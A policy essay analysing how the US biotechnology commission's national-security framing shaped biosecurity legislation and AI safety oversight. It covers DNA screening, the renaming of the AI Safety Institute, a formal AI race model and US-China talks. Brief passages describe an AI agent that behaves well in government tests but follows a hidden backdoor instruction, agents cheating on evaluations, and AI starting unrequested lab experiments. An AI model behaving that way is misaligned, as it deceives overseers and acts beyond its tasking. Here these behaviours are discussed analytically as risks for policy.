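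This kind of argument works well for DNA screening, where safety also serves business interests because established suppliers want every competitor to follow the same rules. It is much less useful for a measure that would cost American companies money without bringing them new customers, such as a rule against publishing a design tool that could make a virus more dangerous. If safety is justified mainly as a way to help America compete, a developer can object that such a rule does not help.

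"Biosecurity" has also taken on a narrower meaning in some discussions. Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security*, a legal guide for companies, groups Washington's concerns under three headings: dependence on Chinese supplies, competition with China, and biosecurity. The biosecurity heading covers Chinese access to Americans' genetic and health data, and Chinese laboratories. It does not discuss accidents or people who order dangerous DNA, both central concerns of biosecurity specialists.

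The guide's example is an unlicensed laboratory that Chinese nationals ran in California, where investigators found infectious agents and laboratory mice. A report by the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party treated the case as evidence of a threat from China, and the operators' nationality was a fair subject for investigators. But the case also exposed weak oversight of private laboratories in general. Closer scrutiny of Chinese companies would not improve oversight of similar laboratories run by Americans.

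### Two bills that coordinate more than they protect

The day after the report came out, the commission's four legislators introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act, which would carry out the report's first recommendation. Young said the act was needed because "we now risk losing our edge to China", according to AZBio, an Arizona trade group. The act would create a National Biotechnology Coordination Office under the President and a committee of officials from the participating departments and agencies.

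Congress Docket's summary of *A bill to authorize the National Biotechnology Initiative, and for other purposes* lists eleven subjects that agency heads would have to address. Biosafety and biosecurity come seventh, after simpler regulation. The order may not reflect priority, but the way the summary groups the agencies' detailed activities is more revealing. The groups are planning, national security, research, data, and commercial products. The national security activities include analyzing foreign threats and protecting biological data from hackers. Studying biotechnology's own risks is part of one item under research, which also covers its benefits and ethical implications.

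The commission doesn't present the act as a safety measure either. Its list of proposed amendments to the 2027 defense bill links the act to four recommendations, and 4.4a is not one of them. The coordination office could still help, because its director would look for gaps in the government's work and could notice that two agencies were each leaving a biosafety problem to the other. But the director's power to coordinate regulation would apply to biotechnology products, such as crops and medicines, and would not clearly extend to research on dangerous pathogens.

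The act has moved slowly for a top priority. The Lobby's *National Biotechnology Initiative Act of 2025* lists a Senate committee hearing on 19 March 2026 as the latest action. Bice later submitted the House version as an amendment to the defense bill. House appropriators took the smaller step of asking the White House science office to report on the resources such an initiative would need.

The stated aim of the National Biotechnology Safety Act, despite its name, is to simplify regulation. "Safety" in the title mostly concerns products, such as whether a gene-edited plant is safe to grow and eat. The bill's sponsors introduced it in the Senate as S. 2697 on 3 September 2025. LegiPlex's *National Biotechnology Safety Act* traces it to a bill from the previous Congress, the Biotechnology Oversight Coordination Act of 2024, whose title describes the current bill better.

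Simpler regulation can make people safer. In a January 2026 paper, the commission proposed exempting familiar products or reviewing them quickly and reserving the closest scrutiny for new ones, according to Mondaq's *NSCEB Paper Outlines Policy Options To Modernize Oversight Of Biotechnology Products*. A regulator who spends less time on another variety of insect-resistant corn has more time for a microbe that nobody has released. This works only if the agencies keep their staff, which the paper also recommends, and if officials can tell early which products are familiar.

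But product regulation applies only to people who ask for approval. Someone who wants to make a weapon will not apply, and a laboratory can have a serious accident with a virus it never intended to sell. A member of Congress could vote for both acts and reasonably believe they had voted for biosecurity, even though the acts leave most of recommendation 4.4a unaddressed.

### The case that biosecurity gained

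Biosecurity gained more influential supporters. The commission's legislators come from both parties, and more than 40 House members had joined a bipartisan biotechnology caucus by the end of 2025, according to NSCEB. These members now hear about synthetic DNA and laboratory safety from people they already work with on manufacturing and defense. Young told *The Washingtonian* in 2026 that the government's job is "to deal with tail risks", meaning unlikely events with catastrophic results.

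The biosecurity field mostly welcomed the report. Two days after its release, the Federation of American Scientists' *Position on National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Final Report* (2025) endorsed it and its recommendations. The endorsement was notable because the federation had joined three other organizations a year earlier in asking the commission for firmer commitments on pandemics. But the problems it said the report could address were a lack of strategy, barriers to commercial products, worker shortages and weak supply chains. Yong-Bee Lim, who worked on global risk there, said the federation hoped to realize the technology's promise "while reducing the risks of misuse". His colleague Nazish Jeffery said advocates should keep refining and adding to the recommendations.

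AI developers also joined the coalition. NSCEB reported that in the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, its sister company for drug design, endorsed five bills that reflect the commission's recommendations. Three would produce or organize biological data, one would help companies expand production, and one, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would require DNA screening.

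The companies would benefit directly from the three data bills, because their models need such data, and the screening bill would cost them very little. Even so, the combination helps biosecurity, because a senator who cares only about medical discoveries now sees the companies that want the data recommending screening too. That makes screening harder to dismiss as an attack on innovation.

The main argument for the security framing is that the alternatives were weak. In 2022, President Biden ordered a broad federal effort on biotechnology that linked innovation with safety, but President Trump later rescinded the order. Advocates who kept talking mainly about public health might have had few listeners in his administration.

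### The case that biosecurity lost

The biggest omission is natural disease. The commissioners left the full range of biological threats to other bodies, and rivalry between countries gives little reason to prepare for natural outbreaks. Yet natural influenza can cause a pandemic, and responding to an outbreak of any origin requires health departments, hospitals and disease monitoring.

Antibiotics are an example. At a Senate hearing in August 2026, Kevin Outterson of Boston University described eleven small companies that had each brought an approved antibiotic to market over the past decade. All nine that had been selling theirs for a meaningful time had gone bankrupt or suffered an equivalent outcome, according to MassBio's *CEO Innovation Policy Update 08.06.26* (2026). New antibiotics are hard to sell despite their value to society, because doctors hold them in reserve so that bacteria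 don't become resistant.

At the same hearing, Rozo spoke about China's growing licensing deals and recommended roughly $1 billion in strategic capital to reduce the risks of new technologies. Such a fund could help a company develop an antibiotic, but it would not create customers. Another of the commission's recommendations would come closer by having the health and energy departments promise in advance to buy certain products, at a cost of $200 million. Antibiotic companies could benefit if officials chose their products over the many other candidates.

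The security framing has done more for old antibiotics than for new ones. China controls the main starting materials for 94% of amoxicillin, according to Mondaq's legal guide, and House appropriators want a plan to make essential antibiotics entirely in the United States. Domestic production would protect patients if China cut off supplies, but it would not help much against a resistant infection, for which doctors need a drug that nobody has invented yet or that a bankrupt company has stopped making.

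The recent cuts to American research programs have probably done more damage to biosecurity than anything in the commission's report. The commission did not recommend these cuts, and its executive director, Caitlin Frazer, told BioSpace that the country now risks being "out-innovated". BioSpace does not report how many of the affected programs worked on infectious disease, so the loss to biosecurity is hard to estimate.

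The cuts show that the security framing does little to protect funding. Competition with China should be a stronger argument for basic research than for any other part of science, yet basic research was still cut. The same argument is unlikely to work better for county health departments.

Cooperation with China on biosafety and biosecurity, which the commissioners supported "where prudent", has also made little progress. In July 2026, legislators introduced two bills on biotechnology diplomacy, but the commission describes their purposes as projecting strength, working with like-minded countries and opening markets. House appropriators would restrict State Department spending that supports or promotes Chinese biotechnology. As the commission summarizes it, this restriction would not forbid talks on laboratory safety, but none of these measures encourages them.

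The commission's defenders could argue that others were already working on the subjects it left out. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense added AI to its technology priorities in 2026, according to the Atlantic Council. It called for better disease monitoring, diagnosis and medicines, tests of AI models, and methods for tracing the source of an outbreak. Much of this would also help against natural disease. But the Bipartisan Commission has no sitting legislators who can introduce its ideas as bills.

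### What the commission can take credit for

Several of the measures in the commission's tally began elsewhere. Legislators first introduced the BIOSECURE Act, which the commission supported, in the previous Congress. It failed there partly because of worries about fair treatment for the companies it named, according to the Pandora Report (2025), a biodefense newsletter.

Proposals for DNA screening also predate the commission's report. The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act was already before the previous Congress, according to Legilist's *Cell biology and embryology*. A House committee approved a new version by voice vote on 29 April 2025, only three weeks after the report, so the report can hardly have caused that vote. The White House's screening and research policies followed from a 2025 executive order on the safety of biological research and an older dispute over experiments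 that make pathogens more dangerous.

Dates alone cannot show who influenced whom, because a bill older than the final report may still draw on the commission's research, which began in 2023. In NSCEB's *Building Momentum* (2024), published nine months before the final report, the commission said that legislators had already put its ideas into larger packages and individual bills. It had also published two papers on gene synthesis security that spring.

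The commission can claim much more credit for the data measures. The bills on the Web of Biological Data, AI-ready data and genomes from public lands closely follow its recommendations, and commissioners sponsor them. Some of these bills would probably not exist without the commission. It can also claim some credit for cloud labs. It had asked for $80 million, and in 2026 the National Science Foundation announced $400 million for a network of laboratories that scientists can program with AI. But the foundation linked the money to the Genesis Mission, a government program that the commission does not run.

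Even provisions that the commission influenced may not change much. Before the 2026 defense act passed, BioCentury's *Defense bill’s China, biotech research provisions likely to have limited impact* (2025) predicted that the restrictions on Chinese firms and the efforts to bring Pentagon-funded research to market would both have modest effects.

The commission put little public effort into biosecurity after its report. NSCEB's *Latest Work* lists about 80 items published between the report's release and 4 November 2026, the day before the new screening policy. They include statements on the Pentagon's list of Chinese companies, the Treasury's investment proposal and the treatment of rare diseases. No item has biosafety, biosecurity or gene synthesis in its title, whereas the commission published two papers on gene synthesis in 2024. Titles are a rough measure, since the newsletters cover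 many subjects.

The DNA rules would therefore probably look much the same without the commission, while the government would have done less about biological data and military biotechnology. The commission did not rescue the biosecurity agenda or cause its main losses. Its clearest failure was asking for a well-funded safety body and then doing little to build support for it. In June 2026 Young named regulatory streamlining and manufacturing infrastructure among the bold ideas still waiting for action, according to IANS, and did not mention the safety body.

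The commission has asked its supporters to choose a way to continue its work in 2027, after it closes. AI companies have a reason to keep pressing for data, manufacturers for pilot factories, and DNA suppliers for common screening rules, but no industry has a similar reason to press for a new inspector of its laboratories.

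## What the security framing does to the AI safety agenda

AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. The commissioners address it most directly in a short passage of section 4.4, where they use the government's handling of AI as a warning for biotechnology.

### The pause letter and the AI Safety Institute

The passage concerns an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published in March 2023. The signatories asked AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety rules. NSCEB quotes the letter's phrase "profound risks to society and humanity" but doesn't explain the risks, one of which was that people might lose control of their civilization to machines.

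The commissioners complain that the government reacted too slowly, taking a year after ChatGPT came out to create the AI Safety Institute, an office at NIST for testing advanced models. They write that this "reactive approach" lowered confidence in the government's ability to oversee such technology. Their endnotes cite the letter, a NIST web page and a news story about ChatGPT's record growth, but no survey measuring confidence.

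The commissioners blame unexpected halts for lost time, money and public trust, and they give AI and genetic engineering as examples. AI is a poor example because no major developer paused. In genetic engineering, leading researchers called a voluntary halt to certain experiments in 1974, scientists at a conference lifted most of it the next year, and federal guidelines followed in 1976. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, started in California that year, and its human insulin reached patients in 1982. One case can't show that halts are harmless, but the United States, which led the field, stopped first and still founded the industry.

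The commissioners object only to unexpected halts. A developer can plan for a halt if it knows in advance which test result would cause one, much as a drug company plans for a failed trial. If a year was too long to wait for an institute that tests AI models, the natural remedy is to test earlier and more often. Many AI safety researchers would support that, but the commissioners did not recommend it for AI.

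### The risks that fit the framing

INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, which came out of an unofficial dialogue between American, Chinese and other experts, offers a useful way to sort the risks. Its glossary extends the standard laboratory terms "biosecurity" and "biosafety" to AI. Biosecurity then includes stopping people from stealing or misusing models and data. Biosafety includes guarding against a model's own faults, such as invented facts or "misaligned outputs", meaning results that depart from what its makers intended.

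The commissioners deal mainly with the first group. The table applies the distinction to a laboratory in which AI directs the robots.

| Risk | Example | Treatment in the commission's report |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A customer hides an order for a dangerous virus among harmless ones | DNA screening, and research on judging unfamiliar sequences |
| Theft | A foreign agency copies the laboratory's data or its model | Cybersecurity for "biological algorithms and data", and limits on data transfers |
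| Accident | A model wrongly rates an engineered microbe as harmless, so staff handle it with too little protection | Better laboratory safety in general, nothing specific on errors by AI |
| Loss of control | An AI agent starts an experiment that nobody asked for | None in section 4.4 |

The problem in the last row of the table falls within a biotechnology commission's subject. It is smaller than the question of whether advanced AI might one day escape human control, which the commission doesn't have to settle. According to the Congressional Research Service, some researchers think that AI tools in automated laboratories could generate experiments "beyond their explicit tasking", and the commissioners want Congress to pay for new cloud labs.

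The omission is easy to understand in a report about rivalry. The government can deter an adversary, sanction it or keep it away from the data, but these measures don't help if an American company has built a model it can't control. The company may have to slow down, and the commissioners see slowing down as a way to lose to a rival.

### Whether a lead buys safety

The commissioners argue that better oversight would help secure America's technological lead. Supporters of racing often make the reverse argument, that a country far ahead can take precautions that one barely ahead has to skip. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model that can be used to test this argument.

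In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

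Suppose there are two teams, each knows what the other can do, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The leader picks a safety level *s*. The second team can respond in two ways:

1. **Undercut the leader.** It wins if it cuts its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Its AI then works with a probability of almost *s* − *d*, and success is worth 1 to it, so it can expect about *s* − *d*.
2. **Hold back.** The leader wins and succeeds with probability *s*. That success is worth 1 − *e* to the second team, so it can expect *s*(1 − *e*).

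The rival gains by undercutting the leader if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* greater than *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as *d*/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, before the rival has a reason to undercut it. Safety can't go above 1, so a leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can be completely safe.

If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. At that level the second team expects a payoff of 0.2 whether it undercuts or holds back, so it has no reason to undercut. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the second team would expect 0.4 from undercutting and only 0.3 from holding back. Raising the enmity to 1 lowers the leader's safety to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%.

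| Lead | Leader's safety at enmity 0.5 | Leader's safety at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Within the model, the commission is right that a wider lead makes the leader safer, and its critics are right that enmity matters, since halving it does as much good as doubling the lead. A policy that raises both can make the leader more or less safe. If the United States widens its lead from 0.2 to 0.3 by means that raise the enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, its safety stays at 0.4. If the enmity rises to 1, its safety drops to 0.3, and the policy has put everyone in more danger.

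Enmity here means how much a team would lose if its rival succeeded. Faster American innovation need not raise it much, but restrictions meant to hold China back might, if Beijing concludes that an American victory would lock it out for good. Anyone in Washington or Beijing who believes the commissioners' claim that the loser "will never catch up" has good reason to treat the other side's success as close to a disaster. The claim has little evidence behind it, but it could still make both sides less careful.

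A stranger result of the model is that more information can make disaster more likely. With two teams, capabilities ranging from 0 to 1 and enmity set at 1, the chance of disaster is one half if nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If everyone knows, it rises to two thirds, because a team that finds a rival close behind has to take risks. A third team raises it to three quarters. Public comparisons of American and Chinese progress, such as the commission's own of June 2026, may therefore do some harm. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can get in the way of trust, and governments need some trust to reach any agreement.

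### Where the model fits biotechnology badly

Armstrong and colleagues had powerful AI in mind, but they thought their model could apply to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. Biotechnology has no single finish line, because a company that is second with a cancer drug can still sell it.

The bigger difference is who can cause the disaster. In the model only the winner's safety counts, because the race ends when the first AI is built. In biotechnology every laboratory's safety counts, because a virus that escapes from a third-rate laboratory is just as infectious as one from the best. If 20 laboratories each have an independent 1% chance of a catastrophic accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 18%, and it hardly matters which laboratory has the most advanced science. Biosecurity specialists also worry about terrorists, who could cause a disaster without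 being in the race.

This weakens the case that a lead in biology protects people. An American lead might let American laboratories take more care, but it would not make Chinese laboratories safer. Shared standards could help with that.

Precautions in biotechnology also differ in how much they slow research. Screening a DNA order delays an experiment slightly, while withholding a useful AI model of viruses from the public might delay a whole field. The theoretical model treats every gain in safety as an equal loss of speed, so it exaggerates the conflict for DNA screening but is more accurate for decisions about which AI models to release.

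### From the AI Safety Institute to a center for standards

On 3 June 2025, two months after the commission's report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

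The center's new duties closely resemble the commission's view of AI risk. It tests models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and looks for backdoors (hidden ways to control a system) in adversaries' AI. It also assesses the state of international competition, defends American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation and works for US "dominance" of AI standards. Loss of control over AI isn't on the list, and the word "demonstrable" makes it harder to add a danger that nobody has yet demonstrated.

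This parallels the commission's work but did not result from it. The Commerce Department's statement doesn't mention the commission, and the commissioners had criticized the government for setting up the institute late, not for caring too much about safety. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's Kennedy School, saw the new name as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness.

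Biosecurity survived the change, probably because it was easy to describe as national security. Specialists had already made that argument. In March 2025, before the commission's report came out, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked the administration to have the institute "or its equivalent" test models for biological risks, as part of a plan to strengthen American leadership in AI. NTI asked the government to elevate the institute as a "vital U.S. national security interest". By October, the Johns Hopkins center was warning that an attack made with AI could "slow or pause altogether" the useful applications of AI in biotechnology. That argument suited officials who feared a pause more than AI, but it is hard to apply to a danger that only a pause could prevent.

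The government has since renamed the center again. In the autumn of 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence"; *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) reports on the order from inside NASA. Researchers use that term for AI far beyond human ability, but in federal documents it now covers an ordinary chatbot. The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its listed duties stayed almost the same (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

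### The biosecurity part of the AI Action Plan

Although the White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, the plan includes a section on biosecurity. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* describes that section's provisions and their origins.

The plan called for the kind of enforced DNA screening rule that the November 2026 policy now sets for federal grantees. It also called for DNA companies to share data so that they could spot a customer who splits a dangerous order among them. Hopkins thinks NIST should appoint an outside body to compare such orders, so that no company sees another's customers, but expects Congress would have to fund it. The third provision has the center and the security agencies build and update tests for AI-related security risks.

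Hopkins traces the screening rule to executive orders by Trump and Biden and notes that it was also among her own center's main recommendations. She mentions the commission only in connection with testbeds and data. One idea in the plan, a program to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands, closely matches a proposal the commission made three months earlier. The resemblance makes influence likely, but Hopkins doesn't say where the idea came from. She suggests leaving out possible pandemic pathogens or restricting access to their data, and she questions whether an expensive American collection should be open to adversaries who could train models on it.

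She also describes a threat that falls under both agendas. A hostile state could release an AI agent that behaves perfectly in government tests but later follows a hidden instruction to make a pandemic virus when a scientist has asked for something harmless. She compares this to concerns about spying through equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. AI safety researchers worry about much the same behavior in models that no enemy has tampered with, because training can produce a model that behaves well only during tests. The danger is the same in either case, and a center that looks for the problem mainly in foreign models could miss it in American ones.

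The plan does tell DARPA to start a program on AI control, robustness against attack and interpretability (finding out how a model reaches its answers), according to the encyclopedia article *AI Action Plan*. So loss of control is part of the government's research plans, though it isn't among the duties of the office that tests models.

### Biological testing at the center now

In May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, and it had already renegotiated earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier effort to beat China through rapid innovation without guardrails. The agreements are voluntary. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has passed no law giving an agency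 broad authority over AI, and that the new DNA policy puts its duties on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of AI models or design tools.

Outsiders can see little of what the center does in biology. Since the renaming, every summary on NIST's list of releases that names a particular model has named a Chinese one, from DeepSeek or Z.ai. This may be because anyone can download those models, while companies show the center their unreleased ones in confidence. But a voter who wants to know whether an American model can help make a virus still has to rely mostly on its developer. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center. They included wider use of American AI, tracking competition with China and protecting US AI from adversaries, but none mentioned biology.

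The nearest published work is in chemistry. DualChem, a set of 600 dual-use questions, whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, came out in October 2026, some 20 months after the center's partnership with Scale AI began. Scale tested roughly 30 models, which answered about half the questions correctly, while the best models answered about two thirds, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered even when they recognized a question as dual use. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale gave no details of other work, so it isn't clear whether a biological version will follow.

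NIST's consortium of outside organizations also dropped "safety" from its name in 2026, but it has a group on chemical and biological security. The group's task is modest. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that it will "share insights" on testing methods.

Specialists want the center to do more about biological design tools. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that the center test the most advanced tools, including noncommercial ones, and that Congress fund it in proportion to its duties. Hopkins would have the center run very few tests and concentrate on dangers that could cause a pandemic, because dozens of costly tests would use up its time on lesser harms. That seems the better plan for an office with limited staff. Expertise is also scarce. Steph Guerra explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in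 the AI Era* (2026) that she built up the government's ability to test models for national security risks while at NIST and now works at RAND.

The center has begun to work on accidents again, although its duties have not changed. Its recent publications include two on problems that can arise without a foreign adversary: a post about AI agents that cheat on evaluations and a set of practices for handling incidents during training and testing.

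### Calls for a slower pace, and talks with China

The center's duties omit loss of control, a risk that AI developers now acknowledge. The Congressional Research Service reports that OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 and a policy framework that Anthropic proposed to governments in June both cover it. Under Anthropic's proposal, developers would have to test for catastrophic risks, reduce them, publish their findings and answer to a government agency.

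Others want development itself to slow down. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over an AI a thousand times more capable than they are, and urged researchers to leave the "default path". Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, shared his essay and called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump, by contrast, said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which he called "almost completely good", though he added that "we have to watch it".

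The commissioners' objection to halts applies to a country that stops alone. If two countries stop or slow down together, the one ahead can stay ahead. In the race model, if both teams agree on complete safety, the leader still wins because each team gives up the same amount of speed. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the agreement raises the leader's expected value from 0.4 to 1 and the second team's from 0.2 to 0.5. But the second team could break the agreement, cut its safety to just under 0.8 and win the race, with an expected value of almost 0.8. Each side would therefore need a way to check on the other. If the enmity were 1, the second team would gain nothing from the agreement.

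In September 2026 Washington and Beijing took a first step, much smaller than such an agreement, by announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The two governments' texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one says "super intelligence". Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks should also help the two sides share good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He added that neither side should have illusions about their differences.

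After the meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. In 2024, President Biden and Xi publicly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding is broader but less firmly established. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

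None of this slows AI development, and the two governments still compete over chips and models. But the plans suit the race model fairly well. In that model, sharing information is a concern when it reveals how capable each team is, but testing methods and incident reports are mostly about safety, and sharing them might lower the enmity a little.

The dialogue's wording is general enough to include biology, where unofficial groups have already done some of the work. A biosafety center at Tianjin University, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Johns Hopkins center have endorsed the INHR/CNAS recommendations. Under these recommendations, governments should test the most capable models for dangerous biological abilities, screen DNA orders and share information about threats. Testers should not make the dangerous organism to confirm a risk, and could use harmless substitutes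 instead.

The same recommendations ask each government to name one office as its technical contact on AI and biology. The center at NIST would be the obvious American choice, since it knows the models and already works with its British counterpart. But its Chinese counterpart would then be dealing with an office whose published duties include checking Chinese AI for hidden malicious behavior and securing American dominance of AI standards.
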